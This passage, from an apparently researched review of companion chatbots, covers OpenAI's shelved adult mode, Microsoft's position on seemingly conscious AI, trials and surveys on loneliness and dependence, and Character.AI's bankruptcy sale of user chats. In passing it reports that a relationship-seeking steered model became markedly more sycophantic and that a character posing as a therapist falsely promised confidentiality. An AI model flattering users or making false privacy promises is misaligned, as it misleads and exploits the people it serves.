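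Turley's explanation of the problem, that the new version wasn't connecting with people, is more revealing than the number. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call that version "safer", though this may be their word and not his. If OpenAI's managers thought that reduced warmth was driving users away, they had a reason to restore some of it. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said the company watches whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. But neither a count of daily users nor an A/B test shows why people return.

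The same month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions. He said ChatGPT could act more like a friend again for users who wanted that, and verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations with it. The available reporting doesn't establish whether Turley's message influenced the announcement. OpenAI introduced friendlier personalities within weeks but never launched the erotic mode.

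### The plan for adult content in ChatGPT

Two months earlier, Altman had cited the lack of such a feature as evidence of restraint. When the interviewer Cleo Abram asked him for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning, he replied that OpenAI hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. He said the company could do many things that would quickly increase growth or revenue but conflict with its long-term aims.

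The October plan was narrower than an avatar like Ani. According to TechSpot, Altman said it would allow "erotica" for verified adults without turning ChatGPT into a pornography generator. He presented it as a matter of principle, saying that OpenAI wanted to "treat adult users like adults". After criticism, he said the company was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He compared the approach to age limits for films and said OpenAI would still treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

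Some OpenAI employees had made the same argument about Replika five years earlier. It is persuasive for an adult who wants help writing an erotic story, which needn't involve attachment to the chatbot. It is weaker for someone who treats ChatGPT as a partner, because sexual conversation could deepen an attachment that they later struggle to end. OpenAI planned to ask a new council of outside experts how erotica might affect users' wellbeing, but Altman announced the feature before the council had considered the question.

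OpenAI delayed the launch of ChatGPT's adult mode from December 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed it again. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reports that the critics feared the feature would encourage unhealthy attachment and expose minors to sexual material.

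OpenAI said it shelved the feature to concentrate on other products, the same reason it gave for closing its video app, Sora, that week. It also said it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). Both reasons may be sincere, but a feature that worries investors may also be bad for business, so shelving it isn't clear evidence that OpenAI put users' wellbeing ahead of growth.

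The Brazilian newspaper article *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the project still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was introducing a stricter version for under-18s, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

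### Microsoft's refusal

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in October 2025 that Microsoft would not build chatbots for simulated erotica and that other companies would. In an essay that August, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, he made a broader case about what he calls "seemingly conscious AI", a system that imitates the outward signs of consciousness so well that people believe it has an inner life.

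Suleyman argues that no evidence shows current systems are conscious, but that a company could soon build one that seems to be. It would need fluent language, a warm personality, a long memory, claims about its own experience and some ability to pursue goals. Most of these features already exist, and developers could combine them with little or no new training. He expects some people would then be so convinced the system is conscious that they would campaign for AI rights, while others would lose touch with reality or with the people around them.

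Suleyman proposes leaving out the features that create the illusion. He argues that an AI should present itself only as an AI, and shouldn't claim to feel jealousy or guilt or appeal to people's empathy by saying that it suffers. Ani's original instructions broke nearly all of these rules. Suleyman's concern about empathy resembles De Freitas's idea that a companion can keep people talking by seeming to need their care, although Suleyman worries more about what society will come to believe than about how long anyone stays in a chat.

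One objection is that a chatbot can seem more or less like a person. Copilot has a memory, a friendly voice and an optional animated face, which Microsoft introduced in the same month that Suleyman made his remarks on erotica. Before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman co-founded Inflection AI, whose chatbot Pi was designed to be kind and supportive. He doesn't object to warmth, and nobody has shown how warm a chatbot can be before users start to attribute feelings to it.

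Refusing to offer erotica probably costs Microsoft less than it would cost xAI. Microsoft earns most of its money from businesses, which may be reluctant to buy office software from the maker of a virtual girlfriend. It also had no large companion business to protect after spinning off Xiaoice. The refusal may be sincere, and it rules out a product that some users clearly want. But it is little evidence of what Microsoft would do if a warmer Copilot brought many more people back each day.

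### How the evidence is selected

The documents about Meta went through several rounds of selection. New Mexico first had to win a dispute over access to chatbot records at a November 2025 hearing, and it was unclear at the time which records Meta would have to produce, according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). The state then chose what to put in its filing, and journalists chose what to quote.

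If one company chose safety over growth in 80 of 100 conflicts and another did so in only 20, an opponent in court could find ten damaging decisions at either company, and the two filings might look the same. Companies also select which decisions to talk about. Altman and Suleyman mentioned their refusals to build certain products because those refusals reflected well on them.

Many decisions to withhold a product never become public. Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) describes a rare exception. The test results can be read as evidence that Meta had developed something dangerous, or that testing caught the danger before release. If Meta held the product back because of the tests, the document records a decision in favour of safety, even though it embarrassed the company.

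New Mexico chose which messages to release, but selective release can't create a warning that nobody gave, so the messages from January 2024 are still good evidence that Meta's safety staff objected to some romantic chatbots at an early stage. The message indicating that Zuckerberg supported some limits is more credible because New Mexico had no interest in showing that he did.

A single decision doesn't reliably show a company's policy, even when the record is complete. OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content in 2021, promised erotica to adults in 2025 and shelved the plan in 2026. To learn how a company usually weighs growth against safety, an outside auditor would need every launch review from a given period, including reviews of products never released, as well as the growth each team expected and the objections its staff raised.

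## Effects on loneliness and wellbeing in adults

Zuckerberg's case for AI friends assumes that they would add to people's social lives. Researchers have tested this with experiments lasting minutes, trials lasting weeks and surveys up to a year apart. Experiments assign people to chatbots at random, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the chatbot. But experiments are short, and most participants are paid to take part. Surveys follow people who chose a companion themselves, but it is hard to separate the chatbot's effect from people's reasons for using it.

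Loneliness is the feeling of having less connection than one wants, so people can feel lonely around others or be content by themselves. Most of the studies therefore measure it separately from time spent with people. They often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people typically differ from the average. Researchers conventionally call an effect of about 0.2 SD small.

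### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) recruited 601 people for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* through a website for small paid tasks. Participants spent 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the same AI but were told it was human, and the researchers kept only the 37% of this group who believed it. The table shows how lonely people felt before and after.

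| Activity | People analysed | Score before | Score after | Change in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −0.25 |
| AI believed to be human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −0.30 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −0.24 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −0.11 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +0.15 |

The AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as another person did, although that person was a stranger on a task website. Loneliness fell about half as much after watching YouTube, and that drop narrowly missed statistical significance, but this doesn't establish that the AI worked better than YouTube.

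The groups were small because the researchers excluded 305 people who failed a comprehension check, most of them because of a confusing question about what they had been asked. The results were in the same direction when the researchers included them. Participants also expected less relief from the AI than they got, so some lonely people may never try a chatbot that would make them feel better for a while.

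People who answer the same questions twice may guess what the researchers hope to see, so in a later experiment De Freitas and colleagues asked about loneliness only after the chat. They still found a benefit. In another experiment, participants talked to a companion every day for a week, and this reduced their loneliness throughout.

The team also compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only basic tasks. The chatbot's conversational skill explained some of the relief from loneliness, but feeling heard explained more. The team assigned people to chatbots at random but did not randomize how heard they felt, so other differences between the chatbots could account for part of the result. For example, a caring chatbot may also be more fun to talk to.

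### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The most direct evidence on a large company's product comes from a trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the study, according to OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025).

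Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice. They were also randomly assigned personal topics (such as what they were most grateful for), impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. This made nine groups of about 109 people each.

By the end of the study, participants were slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less with other people. Both changes were about 0.02 points, on scales of 1 to 4 and 0 to 5 respectively. Every group used ChatGPT, so there was no group without it for comparison, and the season or the holidays could explain changes this small.

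The comparisons between groups are more informative. People who used either voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than those who used text, about a twentieth of a standard deviation. People given personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything.

Even these comparisons aren't purely randomised, because they adjust for time spent with the chatbot. The group with the engaging voice spent about 40% longer each day than the text group. If an engaging voice affects people partly by keeping them talking, the adjustment removes that part of its effect, and an unadjusted comparison could look different. The trial does support the conclusion that none of these formats changed average loneliness by much in four weeks.

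The trial is better known for its correlational finding that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after Fang and colleagues accounted for how lonely and sociable they were at the start. Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users socialised significantly less by the end.

But nobody had assigned those people to use ChatGPT more. Most participants used it for little more than the required five minutes, while one averaged nearly 28. Someone whose partner moved out in the second week might have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT for longer. The questionnaire at the start of the study couldn't capture that, so the correlation doesn't show that the extra time caused the loneliness.

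### Replika, word games and a human stranger

A trial needs a group without a chatbot to show whether using one is better than doing something else. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 US adults to either chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 who finished did their task on more than six days a week, and the researchers checked their screenshots.

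Loneliness and social health (satisfaction with one's relationships and sense of belonging) did not differ significantly between the groups. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 SD or more, well above the quarter of an SD by which loneliness fell after a single chat. The result is evidence against a large benefit or a large harm from three weeks of Replika, but the trial could have missed a small benefit or harm.

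One difference appeared after one and two weeks, when the Replika group expressed a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to, averaging about 1.9 on a five-point scale against 1.5 for the word-game group. The gap had closed by day 21. Talking to Replika may have reminded people that they enjoy company, or left them wanting company it couldn't provide, but the study's questions don't distinguish between these explanations.

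Participants who saw Replika as more human also said it had done more good for their relationships with family and friends. By the last day, this correlation was strong (0.71). But seeing Replika as human was not significantly correlated with Guingrich and Graziano's separate measure of social health. People can believe that a companion is helping their social life without any detectable change in it.

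Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) ran another trial, published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology*, with around 300 first-year university students. For two weeks, the students exchanged daily messages with a randomly chosen fellow student, did the same with a chatbot designed to be very supportive, or wrote a short daily journal. Loneliness fell among those paired with a student, but the chatbot did no better than the journal.

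This result seems to conflict with the 15-minute experiment, in which a stranger and an AI gave equal relief, but over two weeks a fellow student can become a friend, or at least make the campus feel less full of strangers. First-year students are also unusually well placed to benefit because nearly everyone around them is looking for friends, so the result may not apply to a 70-year-old who rarely leaves the house.

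### A trial of chatbots that seek a relationship

Those trials compared a chatbot with another activity, or text with voice. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of companion design itself. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was. They defined a relationship-seeking chatbot as one that jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own, reveals more about itself over time and signals that it cares about the relationship. Ani's system prompt includes instructions for most of these behaviors.

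The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. They could have written it a warm or a cold system prompt, but users can often talk a model out of its instructions. So they changed the model's internal calculations. As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. From thousands of paired examples, one reply seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it, the team trained another list of numbers, a steering vector *v*. During conversations they added it to the activations at one layer:

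new activations = original activations + *λ* × *v*

The number *λ* controls how relationship-seeking the model is. At 0 the model is unchanged, at +1 it is very warm and personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed more relationship-seeking as *λ* rose, with little loss of coherence.

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census by age, gender and race. About a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. Participants were randomly assigned to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1). Random assignment also determined whether they discussed their own lives or UK politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four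 weeks. Of those who began the conversations, 91% finished, and dropout did not differ between the groups.

The next table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. Points are on scales from 0 to 100, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points |
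| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 points |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (−0.05 to 0.05) |
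| Social health after four weeks | 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10) |

Emotional health combined wellbeing, anxiety and depression, while social health combined loneliness and contact with other people. The narrow ranges in the last two rows matter more than the lack of statistical significance, because they make it unlikely that relationship-seeking changed either outcome by more than a tenth of an SD, a much tighter limit than the Replika trial provided. Design features that clearly strengthened the bond had almost no effect on emotional or social health over a month.

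The appeal of a relationship-seeking chatbot also faded. In the first session, people rated it 11 points more engaging than a relationship-avoiding one. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-avoiding chatbot more engaging. A company that tested the two for a single day would overestimate how much people would still prefer the relationship-seeking one after a month. This matters for training, which often relies on ratings of single conversations.

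Attachment did not fade in the same way. Participants' sadness about the week's conversations ending rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all groups, and slightly faster with relationship-seeking chatbots, while their feeling of being understood fell by 1.7. Kirk and colleagues compare this with addiction, in which people may want something more while enjoying it less. This pattern appeared in 23% of participants, while in 45% liking and wanting rose together. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more would show the pattern.

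The comparison with addiction may be too strong. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to permanently lose the chatbot, so it may partly have been ordinary reluctance to say goodbye. Classifying individuals from a few weekly answers is also imprecise. The average results are more reliable because they come from random assignment and a large sample.

Liking and attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5, and the strongest dose put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model scored the equivalent of 0.28. Ordinary assistants were therefore already closer to the dose that produced the most attachment than to neutral or the strongest dose. The average participant might well have found Ani excessive, but Ani's regular users sought her out.

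Giving the chatbot a memory made no difference to participants' emotional or social health and little difference to their attachment, although they could easily tell whether it remembered them. Even without memory, a relationship-seeking chatbot made people feel more strongly that it remembered them. A warm manner may therefore produce some of the effects that companion makers attribute to stored facts, at least in the first month.

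Participants who talked about their own lives finished with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than those who talked about politics. To see whether the personal conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool who had talked to the chatbot only once. Participants who talked about their own lives for a month were no worse off than these people, and those who talked about politics were somewhat better off. This suggests that the personal conversations failed to help rather than caused harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

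The trial also compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of talking to any of them is better than a month without one. Steering the model towards relationships also made it more sycophantic. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, so some of the attachment may have been a response to flattery.

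### Surveys of people who chose a companion

Longer studies have to rely on people who use chatbots by choice. In *How does turning to AI for companionship predict loneliness and vice versa?*, Folk and Elizabeth Dunn (2026) surveyed the same people repeatedly. They found that lonelier people later turned to AI for company more, and that people who turned to AI for company were later lonelier.

The first link, from loneliness to later chatbot use, could mean that loneliness is a reason to use a chatbot. The second, from use to later loneliness, suggests that use might add to loneliness, and together they could form a loop. But the order of events doesn't prove a cause, because something else could lead to both. After a divorce, for example, someone might start using a chatbot within weeks and feel the full loss of shared friends only months later.

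Researchers have studied Character.AI users most closely. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, surveyed each user once. An earlier version of the paper covered about 1,100 people. Those who used chatbots for companionship reported lower wellbeing, particularly if they used them heavily, confided a lot and had little support from other people. A single survey can't show whether the chatbot use or the lower wellbeing came first.

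*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by most of the same researchers, surveyed chatbot users twice, about a year apart. The first survey was completed by 1,182 people and the second by 439. The surveys covered how intensively people used chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. Six questions measured wellbeing, including life satisfaction, loneliness and a sense of belonging.

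The researchers were testing social displacement, the idea that time with a chatbot takes the place of time with people. They split the proposed path into two steps and estimated each in SDs, after accounting for wellbeing at the start:

- People whose chatbot use was 1 SD more intensive at the second survey spent 0.17 SD less time with others in person.
- People who spent 1 SD more time with others had 0.14 SD higher wellbeing.

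The indirect effect is the product of the two steps, −0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024. It is also about −0.02 for both companionship use and confiding. Earlier use was linked to lower wellbeing through continued use, with a similarly small effect of −0.02 to −0.03.

These effects are statistically significant but tiny. An effect of −0.024 SD is roughly 0.03 of a point on the seven-point wellbeing scale, so someone whose chatbot use was 2 SD above average would score only about 0.06 of a point lower through this path. Wellbeing at the first survey predicted wellbeing a year later much more strongly, with a coefficient of about 0.75. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for starting wellbeing and later use, initial chatbot use had no clear direct link with later wellbeing.

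The timing is a bigger problem than the size, because the researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and wellbeing. They therefore couldn't observe whether chatbot use rose before time with people fell. The question also counted time with colleagues and classmates, so someone who had lost a job would report less contact and lower wellbeing. That person might well use Character.AI more in their free time, even if the chatbot hadn't replaced time with anyone.

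The study also lost 743 of its 1,182 participants, or 63%. Most of them had left the recruitment website, so nobody could contact them. But at the first survey, those who came back had used chatbots less intensively and reported lower wellbeing than those who didn't.

Heavy users and people who were doing well were both less likely to return for the follow-up. By the study's estimates, someone 1 SD above average on both measures had less than half the average person's odds of returning, other things being equal. Contented heavy users, who would provide the strongest evidence against displacement, are therefore probably under-represented. The researchers adjusted for each person's estimated chance of returning, which helps correct for measured differences but can't show what happened to the people who left.

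The marked drop in average life satisfaction between the two surveys is misleading, because the people who returned for the second had been less happy to begin with. The mean was 4.99 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among the 439 who returned.

### How relief can coexist with lower wellbeing

A companion can make someone feel better within minutes and still leave them worse off after months. Whether it helps depends on what they would have done otherwise. In the 15-minute experiment, loneliness fell by about 7 points after a chat with the AI or with a stranger and rose by about 5 after sitting alone. Talking to the AI therefore left people about 12 points better off than sitting alone would have, but no better off than talking to a stranger.

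Over months, people who talk to a companion chatbot instead of calling a friend may weaken the friendship. Calling a friend tonight makes the friend more likely to call next week, offer a lift or extend an invitation. An evening with the chatbot gives the same relief but doesn't make any of these more likely. Because both choices feel equally good at the time, the user has no signal that the friendship is weakening. This account of displacement is plausible, but no study has yet followed all of its steps in the same people.

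Relief may also be short-lived. Kirk and colleagues found that people's moods were better after conversations with relationship-seeking chatbots, but found no difference in health at the end of the month. If so, a companion does no harm, but users who judge it by how they feel right after a chat will overrate it.

### Other explanations for the link

The link between companion use and low wellbeing could arise even if companions had no effect, because lonely people are more likely to choose them. De Freitas's review cites a study of students who used Replika in which 90% were lonely, far more than in comparable student populations. A survey of such users would find widespread loneliness even if the app had relieved some of it. This difference in who uses companions probably explains much of the link in one-time surveys. It explains less of the results from Folk and Dunn and from Zhang and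 colleagues, who took earlier loneliness or wellbeing into account.

Heavy and light users may also differ in what happens to them during a study, such as losing a job, falling ill or breaking up with a partner. Adjusting for how people felt at the start can't remove these differences. They could account for the correlation in the OpenAI trial and for all of the tiny indirect effects among Character.AI users. Dropout also casts doubt on the yearly figures, but it explains the OpenAI correlation less easily because everyone in that analysis had completed the month.

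The randomised trials avoid most of these problems and found no large average harm, but they can't rule out harm to the heaviest users. Their participants typically talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes a day, while Character.AI's users at one time averaged up to 93 minutes. A month of the trials' short, scheduled sessions takes too little time to displace much of anyone's social life.

Moderate use probably has little average effect on adults' loneliness or wellbeing. Heavy use may do some harm by replacing time with other people, but the evidence for this is suggestive but weak. An experiment that paid randomly chosen users to take a break from chatbots, like the Facebook experiment, would test this far better than another survey.

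### Who seems to benefit

Companion chatbots most clearly benefit people who want to talk to someone when nobody is available. App reviews are consistent with this. De Freitas and colleagues found that 19.5% of Replika's reviews mentioned loneliness, compared with 0.4% of ChatGPT's. The Replika reviews that mentioned loneliness averaged 4.7 stars, compared with 4.0 for its other reviews. Disappointed users may have left without writing a review, so the ratings may overrepresent grateful users and are a poor measure of how many people the apps help.

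Some people also feel close to the AI they use. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analysed a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially, three-quarters of them through general assistants such as ChatGPT. They sorted respondents into five groups, ranging from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people who had an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for by the AI and more connected to it, but loneliness differed only weakly between the groups. Although the survey took place at one point in time, it suggests that a relationship with an AI can satisfy people without relieving most of their loneliness.

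A companion may help more if it encourages users to reconnect with other people. The best example so far is the wellness companion that made students feel more connected to their university, though unlike Ani, it was built for that purpose. Among ChatGPT users in the OpenAI trial, those who tended to form strong attachments to other people ended the month lonelier than the rest. Fang and colleagues treat this finding as a lead for further research because it came from an exploratory analysis.

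None of the trials described here recruited people because they were isolated, as many housebound or recently bereaved people are. Participants were mostly adults with jobs, partners or classmates, so the average results could mask a worthwhile benefit for someone who has none of these.

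## Dependence, and what happens when the product changes

Emotional dependence on a companion chatbot means needing it to feel well and becoming distressed when it is unavailable. Time spent is only a rough guide to dependence. Someone who chats for hours on a long commute may be just as happy reading a book when the app is down, while someone who sends only a few messages a day may be unable to calm down after an argument without messaging it.

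Attachment can exist without dependence. A user may be fond of a companion and miss it on holiday, yet sleep, work and see friends as usual. Addiction is a stricter term than dependence. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder, for example, requires that people lose control over their gaming, put it ahead of other activities and continue despite harm, normally for at least a year. A widower who needs to talk to a companion every night before he can sleep may be dependent on it without meeting those conditions.

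Researchers often measure dependence with questionnaires, some of which separate practical from emotional dependence. A student who panics because ChatGPT is down the night before a deadline has a practical dependence, since they need it for the essay rather than for comfort. In the four-week ChatGPT trial, people who used the chatbot more scored higher on emotional dependence, but this is only a correlation, as is the trial's link between use and loneliness. Questionnaires miss people who don't notice their reliance or don't want to admit it.

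### Signs of overreliance in real conversations

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for dependence in what users write to their companions. They define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which they don't consider a problem in itself. It becomes overreliance when it grows compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's judgement. They set no limit on the amount of use, because that would mean deciding how much comfort from a chatbot is too much.

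The researchers took 14 behaviours from earlier studies and looked for them in 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They left out histories that contained only role-played stories, since a character's despair may not be the user's own. Separately, they marked any harm that seemed to come from the chatbot or the user's relationship with it.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of the histories, but in only about 10% of users' messages. Five histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any of these behaviours. The researchers found signs of harm, mostly negative emotions, in 12 histories (10.5%).

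The 63% figure isn't a rate of dependence. The most widespread behaviour was treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, and the most frequent was sharing details of one's private life, both of which companion products encourage. Behaviours closer to the ordinary meaning of dependence were rarer. Users depended on the chatbot for comfort in 16 histories and let it judge their feelings for them in 13. In five, they suggested that they didn't need to talk to anyone else. The researchers found only one instance of a user returning compulsively.

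Compulsive returning would be hard to detect in these data because only 63 participants' files had usable dates, and half of those covered no more than a few hours. The donors were English-speaking volunteers, so the study can't show how common dependence is among companion users in general, let alone users of ChatGPT. The list of harms includes "dependency" and "attachment", so some of the overlap between overreliance and harm comes from the method.

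One participant's case shows how much a companion can comfort someone and how much a change in its behaviour can hurt. She treated a chatbot called Alaric as her romantic partner and credited it with helping to keep her alive, but complained that it no longer sent her poems and flowers. She also felt guilty about not making enough time for it.

A company might want to detect dependence automatically, and Nguyen and colleagues found that freely available language models could recognise 12 of the 14 behaviours reasonably well. But one message in five showed the behaviour in their tests, whereas dependence on the chatbot for comfort appeared in only 1.4% of users' real messages. Suppose a detector catches 80% of such messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Its flags would be correct 80% of the time in the tests but less than 20% of the time in real conversations, so a company that acted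 on every flag would mostly interrupt users whose messages showed no such dependence.

### A relationship that a company controls

Human partners can also change or leave, but a company can alter a companion chatbot overnight or start charging users to talk to it. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a platform changed or ended companions that people were already using. In 11 cases, a companion or an entire service disappeared. In others, the company limited how much people could talk or what they could talk about, or replaced the underlying model. Safety or regulation was a reason in 15 cases, and money or company strategy in 11.

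Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 without announcing it first. Users could still talk to their companion, but it now refused intimacy it had previously accepted. According to research by De Freitas and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, some users felt their companion was no longer the same individual, mourned it and reported worse mental health. In March, Replika restored the feature for people who had signed up before February.

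OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the protests of August 2025, but only for paying customers, so some people had to pay for a relationship that had been free. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Eight months later, supporters were still campaigning to save it, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The model remained available to software developers, though OpenAI was about to retire the oldest version.

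In October one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that people could run it themselves. This would free users from OpenAI's decisions, but nobody could then withdraw or correct a model known for flattery. The size of the campaign doesn't show how many people are dependent. A study of the protests, also cited by Do and colleagues, found that people objected to losing a useful tool and to having no choice, as well as to losing a companion.

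On 15 July 2026, the day new rules on human-like AI took effect in China, at least two large platforms there removed companions that users had made themselves. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a magazine article based on more than ten interviews, describes Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong. She often worked until nearly one in the morning and then wrote to her companion, Ai Rui, that she had finally finished. Although she knew the date of the shutdown, she hadn't thought about saying goodbye. That evening she told him to wait for her to come home and cook, and the app responded that the agent had been deleted.

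Xiao Jing, a graduate student, saw the notice on 3 July, 12 days before the shutdown. Her platform suggested taking screenshots or selecting chats by hand to import into a separate app. She found this unrealistic, partly because someone else had created the character. Some users exported more than a million characters of text and tried to rebuild their companions on their own computers. Others refused to try because they thought a copy with the same memories would still be someone else.

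### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

A companion can also outlast the company that made it, and then someone else acquires both the companion and what people have told it. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The platform held chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of which belonged to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

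The opening bid of $10 million came from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company registered one day before Character.AI chose its offer. Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the agreement neither required the buyer to keep existing privacy protections nor limited how it could use or pass on the data. The data included internal risk scores for users Character.AI had flagged. Rijo (2026) explained in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order allowing the transfer without asking users for consent again.

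Forty-two attorneys general objected, arguing that state law barred the sale of minors' chats and other sensitive conversations. Users had reason to expect privacy, although the app's characters had no power to guarantee it. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that when two consumer groups tested the app, a character posing as a therapist promised that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me".

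The court made Character.AI name the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. It also ordered an independent privacy expert to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026).

Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won its sales auction with a bid of more than $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Adults' accounts, characters and chat histories are to move to the new owner, but under-18s' accounts and data are excluded. The company says this is not a sale to a data buyer, because the new owner will keep the platform running. The court is due to consider the deal on 7 and 8 December.

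Adult users have conflicting interests in this sale. They could lose the companion they know if their chats are deleted, but transferring the chats would give the buyer what they said in confidence. Character.AI could let each user choose between transfer, export and deletion. A buyer would probably pay less if many people chose deletion, so the company and its creditors have a reason not to offer the choice.

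### Which changes brought the worst reactions

Do and colleagues compared reactions across platforms by analysing about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments on 19 of their 30 cases. The posts came from forums about the products and ran from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. The researchers used software to classify whether each post expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure the tone of grief. They estimated how far each measure jumped on the day of the change and how its trend shifted afterwards. To allow for wider events, they tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

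They compared the cases on four yes-or-no questions. Did the change remove or severely restrict something that sustained the relationship? Were the users especially vulnerable, such as children? Did the company fail to explain the change properly in advance? Did it fail to offer practical help, such as a way to export chats or continued access to the old model? Only two of these factors made a clear difference to the immediate reaction. The table shows changes in the odds that a post expressed each feeling, with 95% intervals in brackets.

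| Feeling expressed | Average change | Extra if the relationship was interrupted | Extra if the company gave no practical help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | +12% (−1 to +25) | +46% (+10 to +91) | No clear difference |
| Anxiety | +10% (0 to +21) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Stress | +6% (0 to +12) | +12% (−1 to +28) | No clear difference |
| Loneliness | No clear change | +35% (+3 to +77) | +49% (+7 to +108) |
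| Depression | No clear change | +10% (−1 to +21) | +8% (−3 to +19) |

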